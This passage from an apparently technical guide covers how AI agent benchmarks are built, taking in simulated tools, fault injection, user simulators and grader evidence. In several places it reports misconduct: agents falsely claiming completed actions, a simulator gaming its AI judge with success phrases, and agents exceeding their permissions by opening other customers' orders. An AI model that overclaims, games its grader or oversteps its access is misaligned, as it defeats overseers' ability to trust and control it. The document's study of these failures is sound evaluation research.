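Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools in four benchmarks: MedAgentBench, tau2-bench, AgentDojo (a security test for agents) and MM-ToolSandbox (a test of tools that handle images as well as text). They confirmed seven tool defects and also confirmed that the MedAgentBench grader relies on the success message. They had picked two of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, so the total is weak evidence of how common such defects are. AgentDojo was the only benchmark in which they then checked every tool that changes records. At least 5 of those 25 tools did not behave as described.

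People reading code made seven of the eight original findings, and a simple scan of the source produced the eighth. The automatic checker mainly confirmed faults by running the tools, though it did find one new defect in a further set of 12 AgentDojo tools. A tool for cancelling calendar events is described as removing them from the calendar, but cancelled events still appear in listings.

To measure what the checker misses, the researchers planted 51 defects in real tools. The checker detected 11, missed 33, and gave no verdict on 7. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the planted defect, but none of the test calls exposed it. The checker also raised false alarms on two of five harmless cases. In one, it gave a hotel-booking tool the same date with and without a seconds field, got identical bookings, and reported that the tool was ignoring the date.

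So a violation is a reason to investigate a tool, and a clean result is weak evidence that the tool works. For a shop with five or six tools, I expect that reading each tool's code beside its description would find more problems than the checker alone. Replaying calls from real logs could reduce the checker's high number of misses, because these calls reach situations that generated calls don't.

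### Comparing a simulated tool with the real one

A contract audit compares a simulated tool with its description, which may leave out much of what the real tool does. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, compared simulated tools with real ones. Their benchmark covers personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace platform Lark, which are hard to test live because they need private accounts. The researchers called the real tools with valid and invalid inputs and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a program that reproduced each tool's recorded behaviour.

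A fair comparison requires the real tool and the simulator to start from the same state. If a real call succeeds because a certain colleague exists in the account, a simulator without that colleague will fail even if its logic is perfect. The researchers therefore worked out what the records must have contained just before each of 50 recorded Lark calls and loaded them into the simulator. They also tested a simulator based on the documentation alone.

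| Basis of the simulator | Real successes reproduced | Real failures reproduced | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-only simulator rejected more than half of the valid calls, which the researchers attribute to made-up constraints. An agent tested on it would have failed for reasons that don't exist in Lark. The 94% agreement is much better, though with 50 calls the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Agreement means only that both tools accepted the call or both rejected it. Because every call began from a freshly rebuilt state, the comparison can't detect errors that build up over a long run.

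### When a language model plays the tool

Some builders have a language model answer each tool call instead of writing a program to do it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this. In each of 400 samples, the model received the current records, a tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. *EnvSimBench* then compared the model's answer with what the code actually did.

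When a tool call should change nothing, the models left the records alone at least 99% of the time. When it should change something, they got the resulting records exactly right in 10% to 23% of samples. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for a single change and at most 4% for five. Models often left out side effects, and on the larger updates many predicted no change.

The models predicted the replies much more accurately than the records. In samples with at least three changes, four of the models gave a perfectly correct reply alongside 50% to 64% of their wrong predictions about the records. In the refund shop, the agent would read a normal confirmation while the ledger was wrong, and neither the agent nor someone reading the transcript would notice.

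These figures probably overstate the problem in one way, because a single wrong timestamp makes the whole prediction wrong, and no model can predict a clock time without running the code. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. However, they were given the full records and source code, whereas a model that simulates a tool from the conversation alone must also keep track of what has already changed. A sensible compromise is to let a program keep the records and use the language model only to write text, such as a customer's email.

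The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, score simulated replies less strictly. An AI judge compares each reply with the real one and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness from 1 to 5. The average becomes a score out of 100. How closely the reply must match depends on the content:

- Content that follows from the agent's actions, such as the result of a calculation, must match exactly.
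- Content that was in the environment beforehand, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible and in the right format.
- Details that vary from run to run, such as timestamps and process numbers, only need a valid format and range.

The best model, which the team had trained for this purpose, scored 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. No model scored above 38 on simulated web searches. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct replies.

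Allowing plausible content makes sense when nobody could guess the real value, but it can be too generous for a test. For example, a shop's records would already contain an order's delivery date, and a plausible date that is two weeks off can turn a valid refund into a forbidden one. The builder has to give the simulator every such fact at the start. The Qwen Team likewise found that their simulator was useful for training agents only when its initial state was detailed enough.

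A simulator trained against a judge can learn to raise its ratings without simulating the tool more accurately. The Qwen Team's model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its simulated replies, because the judge rated replies with them more highly. An agent could easily take such a phrase as confirmation of a change that never happened. The team countered this with exact-match rules and programmed checks that such phrases couldn't influence.

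### Putting failures back in

A simulated tool can match its description and still be too easy to use, because real services sometimes time out or return incomplete answers. In *fault injection*, the builder restores this difficulty by placing a layer of software between the agent and the tools. The layer passes most calls through but deliberately disrupts some.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines each fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's reply, and whether a retry can succeed. A retry can work after a brief timeout, for example, but not while an account is suspended. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), average task-completion scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under injected faults. Most of these faults were permanent, so the drop measures performance under severe stress and doesn't predict performance in ordinary use.

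The builder also has to choose between a fault rate per call and a rate per run. If each call fails independently with probability λ, a run with n calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If each call has a fault with probability λ = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a run of three calls and 65% for a run of ten. Longer tasks therefore become harder for a reason unrelated to the task itself. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets its fault rate per step. It uses the same set of random seeds for every method it compares, so that one method doesn't do better merely because it drew fewer faults.

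The kind of fault matters as well as the rate. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault partway through each run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in an otherwise normal reply. Later calls worked normally, so the agent had a chance to recover. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error but only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, partly because the environments produce some errors of their own. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference.

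Builders who inject mainly explicit errors will therefore miss the faults that agents handle worst. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a mix in which timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90% of the faults, and incomplete replies make up 5%. These proportions may well reflect how often each fault occurs in practice, but a test of whether agents notice bad data needs far more faults that return bad data without an error message.

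Tests that inject faults also need a comparison with fault-free runs. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it left the same final state as the same model did without a fault. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing-tool fault clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. Without the baseline, a builder would have blamed the other faults for differences that arise by chance.

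Under the disclosure rule, an injected wrong value is a defect, because the tool returns something other than what its description promises. It is still legitimate if the real tool fails in the same way and the builder knows exactly where the fault is. The harness should log every injected fault, and the grader should work from the true records. If the lookup tool gives a false delivery date, the builder must also decide in advance what a good agent could have done about it. A wrong refund is a fair failure if the agent could have discovered the error, for example through a second lookup. Otherwise, the run measures the tool's reliability rather than the agent's.

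## Testing with simulated users

The refund test needs customers as well as tools. Most builders have a language model, called a *user simulator*, play the customer. A fixed list of customer messages won't work, because the agent asks different questions in different runs and each reply has to fit the question. Paying people to chat with every new version would be slow and expensive.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the usual pattern. The simulator gets an instruction that the agent can't see, and it reads the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. She is also sad and in debt, and she keeps her messages very brief. When the simulator sends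 a stop signal, a program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts.

This comparison works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If Mei had no preferred payment method, she might choose differently in each run. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. The resulting customers are unusually sure of what they want. They also can't decide they no longer want it, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, whereas a real customer may give up halfway through.

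### How the customer changes the task

Suppose two customers have the same model of kettle with the same fault. One opens with the order number, the delivery date and a description of the fault, while the other writes only "kettle's broken". Both conversations should end with the same refund, but in the second the agent has to work out what to ask.

Splitting up information can make a task harder even when the total amount stays the same. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), two models became much less reliable once a task arrived in two or more pieces, although their best performance fell only slightly.

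*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, with seven user simulators on 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. All the simulators were instructed to wait until the agent asked for information, yet their most common fault was disclosing it too early, with 480 cases. They strayed from their goals in 134 cases.

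The agent's success rate was 52 percentage points lower on average when the simulated customer strayed from its goal, but only 4 points lower when the customer disclosed information early. Among successful runs, though, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed too much, so it received the same score for doing less of the work that the test was supposed to measure.

A customer's tone may affect an agent's score less than the customer's requests do. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) compared cooperative simulated customers with ones who changed the subject, lost patience or requested unavailable services. Impatience lowered the agents' success less than the other behaviours did, although it made them apologise far more.

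### The τ-bench study with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 adults in the United States. Three people played the customer in each of 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. They used the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same automatic grader throughout.

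The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

Human and simulated customers also wrote differently. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later answered "I am not sure" to a question about the order. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took eight customer turns with the human and three with GPT-4o.

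The table compares people with GPT-4o and two models trained for imitation: UserLM-8B, which imitates users of AI systems, and CoSER-8B, which plays characters.

| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Turns with polite wording | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
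| Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |
| Identifiers per turn, such as order numbers | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |

These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The figures for switching cover all customer turns, including those where the agent had made no mistake.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating through errors and never getting properly frustrated. This is plausible, but they didn't test how much each behaviour contributed. Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that volunteering information early explains little of the difference by itself, at least for a strong agent that would have asked for it anyway.

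Four of the 31 simulators were specialised models trained to imitate users or to behave like people. The agent scored below the human baseline with all four. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions; UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The low scores are therefore not necessarily evidence of realism.

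*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM-8B, reports that such models simulate users better than GPT-4o does. The two results are compatible because UserLM-8B learned to imitate a broad audience, while a simulated τ-bench customer must follow a detailed script. If the simulated customer loses track of the script, the agent fails for a reason that has little to do with real customers.

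### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the *User-Sim Index*:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D terms cover communication style, the pattern of disclosure, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features like those in the table. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity score is

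100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical values would give 100.

ECE (expected calibration error) measures how far the agent's success rates with simulated users differ from its success rates with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks. Because the differences are absolute, groups where the simulator is too easy don't offset groups where it is too hard. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

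When the researchers compared groups of participants with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

ECE makes up only a sixth of the index, so a builder who wants to predict success rates should look at it separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as the human comparison, and an index of 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked as the better simulator, with an index of 62.1, even though its ECE was 0.339, which means its success rates were off by an average of 34 points.

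*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found a similar mismatch using 483 conversations from the human study. It tested PPol, a method that writes more human-like personas for a simulator. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the customer, PPol did best on one measure of natural behaviour, though its developers had tuned it on the same kinds of features that the measure uses. But the agent's success rate with PPol differed from its rate with people by 34 points, compared with 21 points when the same model played the customer without a persona.

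The index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the index detected none of them. This was a demanding test, because the index was developed for customer service and the tasks involved building things like web apps. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed the measures and the faults together.

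One of the planted faults cut the simulator's conversations short. This even made the simulator look more realistic by some measures, because it normally wrote more messages than real users and the shorter conversations brought its averages closer to theirs.

### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation in the τ-bench study, participants said whether the agent had achieved their goal. They were about as likely to call a run successful whether or not it had earned the reward. They judged 70.6% of the runs with a reward of 0 to be successful, compared with about 67% of the runs with a reward of 1. They judged the other 33% of the runs with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

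This disagreement is not visible in the overall success rates. The reward and the human judgments differed on almost half of the runs, yet if 63.6% of the runs earned the reward, these percentages imply that people judged about 68% successful.

The participants' judgments and the reward may have measured different things, so this result doesn't mean that the reward was wrong half the time. The participants judged whether they had got what they wanted. The reward depends on whether the database matches the outcome that the policy allows and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts. If the refund agent breaks the shop's 30-day rule and refunds a customer on day 45, the customer will be pleased, but the reward should be 0. If it correctly refuses, the reward should be 1, but the customer won't get the refund they wanted.

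The survey had a separate answer for tasks the agent couldn't complete because of a policy it had clearly explained, and 81% of the runs given this answer had earned the reward. Other disagreements may come from all-or-nothing scoring, since one missing figure can give an otherwise good run a score of 0. The reward also has known flaws, such as passing an agent that does nothing when the right response is to refuse.

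The shop therefore has to decide what it means by success. The database comparison is more relevant if the shop mainly wants the agent to follow the refund policy. If it also wants customers to come back, it needs their opinions, which the reward barely reflects. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were nearly the same for runs with and without the reward.

A language model's ratings aren't a good substitute for people's opinions of an agent. When GPT-5.1 answered the survey, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

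### Which customers the simulator represents

A simulator that matches the average customer may still match particular groups poorly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's retail tasks and a GPT-4o agent. They first changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

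The researchers then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four tasks from a set of 18. They had chosen the 18 tasks so that the agent's success rates with a simulator were evenly spread from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%.

With American participants the average was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower. But the calibration error, calculated across six difficulty levels, was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

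Chance probably explains some of this. The difficulty levels came from only five runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time. That task would then probably look easier in new runs, even with the same simulator. But chance can't easily explain the differences between groups of speakers, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

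| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

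The 11-point difference between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences in success between countries were not significant. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the dialect difference was 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tested with the standard simulator would get a single success rate, which would not show that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

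The participants in both human studies were acting, which is a weakness. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of the human errors, such as giving the wrong order number, would also happen in a real shop. But if a participant misreads the script and asks for the wrong lamp, the conversation will fail the database comparison, whereas a real customer who asks for that lamp presumably wants it. Success rates with actors may therefore be lower than with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to screen out poor role-playing.

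Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used logs of real chatbot conversations, so the users weren't acting. When the assistant challenged a user's position, 20.5% of the users who replied pushed back, compared with 8.2% when it endorsed the position. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded more to whether the assistant was right, pushing back after challenges 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 49% when it judged the assistant incorrect.

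In the refund shop, a simulator like this might protest when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, while many real customers would believe the agent and leave. The test would then give the agent a second chance it wouldn't get in real use. Some other simulators, including Claude Opus 5.5, came closer to real users' sensitivity to disagreement, so builders need to check the simulator they plan to use.

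### Making simulated customers more realistic

Builders can start by preventing the simulator from revealing everything at once. Jain and Sandhu's simulators showed that an instruction to wait isn't enough. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved some of the customer's knowledge into tools in *τ²-Bench*. In their telecom tasks, the simulated customer has an imitation phone and must call a tool to find out, for example, whether airplane mode is on. They found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail, where the customer has no tools. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

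Tools can't stop the simulator from revealing facts that are already in its instruction. Jain and Sandhu describe a simulated telecom customer who gave his name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. In the refund test, a program could store the order number and delivery date and pass each to the simulator only when the agent asks for it. Some real customers send everything at once, so the builder should use past chats to decide how often the simulator does the same.

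Asking a simulator to act more like a person can make it less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a persona prompt based on their findings to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small test of one prompt, so another might do better.

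Other prompts have also had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased it by 8.6.

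Testing an agent with several simulators shows how much its score depends on the choice of simulator. If the score ranges from 67% to 76% across simulators, a two-point improvement with one of them is weak evidence of progress. Averaging the scores won't remove an error that the simulators share, though, and most general-purpose simulators in the τ-bench study were too easy.

Keeping one simulator out of development also helps. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. The gap that appeared with people also appeared with simulators the assistants hadn't trained with.

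Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend tuning a simulator on one set of human conversations and checking it on another, with different users and tasks. Otherwise the simulator may match only the people it was tuned on. Kantharuban and Mueller trained their persona method on other collections of conversations, then checked it against the τ-bench study. When the method invented new customers, the error in the agent's success rate fell from 21 points to 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rose from 21 to 32 with Llama 3.1 8B, and hardly changed with GPT 5.4 Mini. A builder who switches the underlying model should therefore check the simulator again.

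### What simulators are still good for

Simulators are fast and repeatable, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend them for broad comparisons between agents. They suggest then having human users repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty, to check whether the agents' ranking holds. The results from these users can also help correct the simulated scores.

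Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they provide limited evidence for these rankings. A simulator could produce the wrong ranking. For example, if the simulated customer volunteers the order number, the test won't show the difference between an agent that always asks for it and one that tends to guess.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared the rankings of agents produced by six user simulators with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that best reproduced the real users' ranking was not the one that behaved most like them. A shop that only wants to choose between agents should therefore check how well a simulator reproduces that ranking instead of looking for the most lifelike simulated customer.

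Simulators also help find faults. If the agent refunds the wrong order for a polite customer who explains everything clearly, it will probably do no better with a confused one. Someone should still read the transcript before changing the agent, since the simulated customer may have caused the failure.

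## Recording enough for the grader to see what happened

Even with realistic tools and customers, the grader can judge a run only from its record. Suppose the shop gives its grader only the conversation. In one run, the agent writes "I've refunded $40 to your card", and the payment log contains the refund. In another, the conversation is identical but the payment log is empty. The first run succeeded and the second failed, but the grader receives the same text for both, so they have the same chance of passing. A better-worded rubric or a more capable grading model would not help the grader tell them apart.

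### What a missing record does to the score

Let q be the share of failed runs whose records are identical to those of successful runs. A grader that passes every success also passes all of these failures, so its false pass rate f is at least q. It follows that

score ≥ E + (1 − E)·q

In the earlier example, the refund agent truly succeeded in 60 of 100 test runs. Suppose that in 8 of the 40 failures it announced a refund that never went out, and the conversation looked just like a successful one. Then q = 0.20, and a grader that passes all the successes gives a score of at least 0.68.

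The grader can lower f by rejecting some of these conversations, but it will then reject successes too. If the look-alike failures leave the same mix of records as the successes, the grader passes the same share s of both, so

f ≥ q·s

The stricter rubric in the earlier example cut f from 0.20 to 0.05 while keeping s at 0.95. A grader that sees only the conversation could not do this. To reach f = 0.05, it would have to pass at most 0.05 / 0.20 = 25% of the successes, which would lower the score to 0.17 or less. Adding the payment log reduces q to zero, and the grader can then tell successes from failures with a single criterion, that the log contains a refund of the right amount.

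If the missing record can't be obtained, the grader can at least mark the result as unknown. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) allows an obligation to be "unresolved" as well as satisfied or violated. With only the conversation to go on, the shop's grader would mark 68 runs unresolved and at best recognise the other 32 as failures. The shop could then conclude only that the agent succeeded in at most 68% of runs.

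Missing evidence can also make a grader too harsh. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a grader may lack facts about the world as well as about the run. If it can't look them up, it may reject a valid approach simply because the approach is unfamiliar.

The consequences are worse if the developer also trains the agent on the grader's verdicts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when people see only part of what happened, training on their judgments favours behaviour that looks good to them, whether or not it is good.

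### How often the record is the problem

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench for failures in which the agent's last message claimed it had completed an action. These false successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check some of the results. A grader that reads only the last message could pass all of them.

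These percentages don't measure q, because the messages differed from those of successful runs. A simple program that counted words and word pairs distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. (AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Five language models, which usually read the full trajectory, never exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when Advani added the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. So the record contained useful clues that the models missed, and a fuller record alone might not have corrected their verdicts.

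*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found a case where the record did seem to be the main problem. On a task where the evidence of success lay outside the transcript, a model judge accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse. On a second task, where the transcript contained the evidence, the judge rejected unproductive changes. An early version of the experiment cut the judge's input short, and the judge wrongly reported progress at a rate of 0.17 even on the second task. The rate fell to zero once the researchers supplied the full input, the exact changes and the earlier verdicts.

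### What each kind of evidence shows

A test can record several kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it shows in the refund shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | What the agent told the customer | Whether the agent did it |
| Trajectory | Every tool call, its inputs and the tool's reply | A change that the tool reported but never made |
| Service logs | The requests that reached each service | Actions outside those services; a request that the service accepted but didn't carry out |
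| Final state | The orders and refunds left at the end | A wrong refund that the agent later reversed; a look at another customer's order |
| Checks during the run | The ledger at chosen moments | Anything that happened and disappeared between checks |

Developers have begun to track false claims in their agents' final answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the reports Anthropic publishes with its Claude 5 models now include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

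The trajectory is much better, but it can still mislead when a tool's reply is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop. The test's network layer sent back a forged success response, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order. The trajectory would show a return request and a confirmation, just as in a successful run, so a grader would have to check the order's status to detect the failure. MedAgentBench's grader can miss failures in the same way because it accepts the harness's success message as proof of a write.

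The final state would settle that case, but it doesn't show how the agent reached it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores process and outcome separately for this reason. An agent that does its best and reports an obstacle outside its control can get full marks for process while failing on outcome. The final state alone might not distinguish that agent from one that did nothing, as with τ-bench's impossible airline tasks. When an agent's claims conflict with its screenshots, the grader goes by the screenshots.

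Screenshots can change verdicts in both directions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), removing them changed 12 verdicts by one model judge and 13 by another. It also roughly halved how often either judge detected that a benchmark had failed a successful run. The paper recommends publishing screenshots, actions, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and state changes with the scores, so that others can find such errors.

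### Claw-Eval's three channels

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combined several kinds of evidence in a benchmark of 300 tasks with 2,159 rubric items. Each run has three phases:

1. *Setup.* The harness creates an isolated workspace and puts the task's files in it. Any imitation services, such as email or customer records, run outside the workspace. Each one logs every request from the moment it starts.
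2. *Execution.* The agent works through its tools while the harness records the trajectory outside the workspace. The grading scripts and reference answers are not there yet, so the agent can't find them.
3. *Judging.* Once the agent has stopped, the harness brings in the grading scripts and captures a snapshot of the final state, for example by displaying a web page that the agent built. The grader then uses the trajectory, the service logs and the snapshot.

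The three channels can expose different mistakes. If the refund agent tells a customer it refunded $40, the service log might show a request for $400, and the final state would show whether the shop recorded the $400 refund.

To see what the extra evidence contributed, Ye and colleagues compared their grading system with a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model received the full conversation, every tool call and the grader's source code, but no service logs or snapshots. Across more than 2,000 runs by five agents, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%), in which an agent did not recover from tool errors. A safety violation might be sending an email when the task was only to sort the inbox.

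This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing records, because the full system found the safety violations by matching text in tool-call inputs, which were also in the transcript that the model read. Ye and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the model's unreliable text matching and partly to its tendency to excuse the agent's behaviour. The 44% is also imprecise, since with 27 violations the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%. The result is a good reason to let a program check exact rules. To measure the value of the logs, someone would have to run the same program and model with and without them.

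Claw-Eval also uses its records to test recovery from faults. Its robustness score covers the types of tool that returned an injected error, and is the share of those that later gave the agent a successful reply. Retrying a failed call therefore raises the score only if a retry succeeds.

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues made calls to the imitation services fail at rates of up to 60%. The share of tasks that an agent passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, falling by 3.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rising by 1.2 for GLM-5-Turbo. The share passed in all three attempts fell by 14.3 and 12.4 points for the same models, and by 24.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A builder who kept only each agent's best run would have missed most of this decline. The injected faults were all error messages or short delays, so the experiment didn't test how agents handle services that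 return wrong data.

### Violations that leave a correct result

An agent can reach the right result by doing something it shouldn't. The refund agent might open three other customers' orders before it finds the right one and refunds it correctly. Neither the final answer nor the ledger would show that it had opened the other orders.

HarnessAudit, a framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), checks for such violations in 210 tasks, including refunds. Most of the tasks run in mock services. The framework records tool calls, data access and messages between agents in an append-only log, and saves the environment before and after each run. Afterward, a program compares the log with rules that the agents never saw, such as which order numbers each agent could use.

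The results show how much a final-result score can miss. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for task completion and 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for permissions. A test that recorded only completion would have put Claude well ahead.

Liu and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the permission score for every violation, and they count using an unnecessary tool as a minor violation. Longer runs offer more chances to lose points, and a score of 0.34 doesn't mean that 66% of the agent's actions were dangerous. Because the framework keeps the log and the final database, a shop that disagrees with these penalties could regrade the old runs under its own rules.

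### Four graders with different access

A saved final state is useful only if the grader can read the relevant parts. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* tested this with BankerVerifierBench, a set of 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produced spreadsheets, slides and other documents. The rubrics contain 2,464 pass-or-fail criteria. Two practising bankers judged every criterion independently and agreed on 92.1% of them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). A senior reviewer settled the disagreements, and the researchers used the final verdicts as the correct answers.

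They compared four graders:

- AutoRubric reads the trajectory, including tool calls and replies, but can't open the files.
- Archipelago compares the files before and after the run, turns the changed documents into text, and grades from that text.
- Agent-as-a-Judge (AAAJ) follows a fixed sequence of steps to find and read files.
- Gandalf, which the researchers built, is itself an agent. It works in a copy of the finished workspace and chooses which files to open and which checks to run.

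The researchers also tried the graders on OpenClaw, an unpublished set of 24 personal-assistant tasks with 396 criteria. Many of the criteria depend on whether a tool changed something, for example by sending a message or creating a calendar event. The table gives results with Gemini 3 Flash as the grading model. The last two columns give s and f for single criteria instead of whole runs, calculated from the paper's error counts.

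| Grader | Error, banking | Error, OpenClaw | s, OpenClaw | f, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% | 96% | 6% |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% | 50% | 3% |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% | 96% | 10% |
| AAAJ | 18.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 21% |

Archipelago did nearly as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks, where most of the work was in documents and their text kept most of the evidence. On OpenClaw its error rate doubled, almost entirely because it marked half of the criteria that the agents had met as unmet. This probably happened because text from changed files often doesn't show what a messaging or calendar tool did, and the grader treated the missing evidence as a failure. It would have reported that the agents met 22% of the criteria when they had met 40%.

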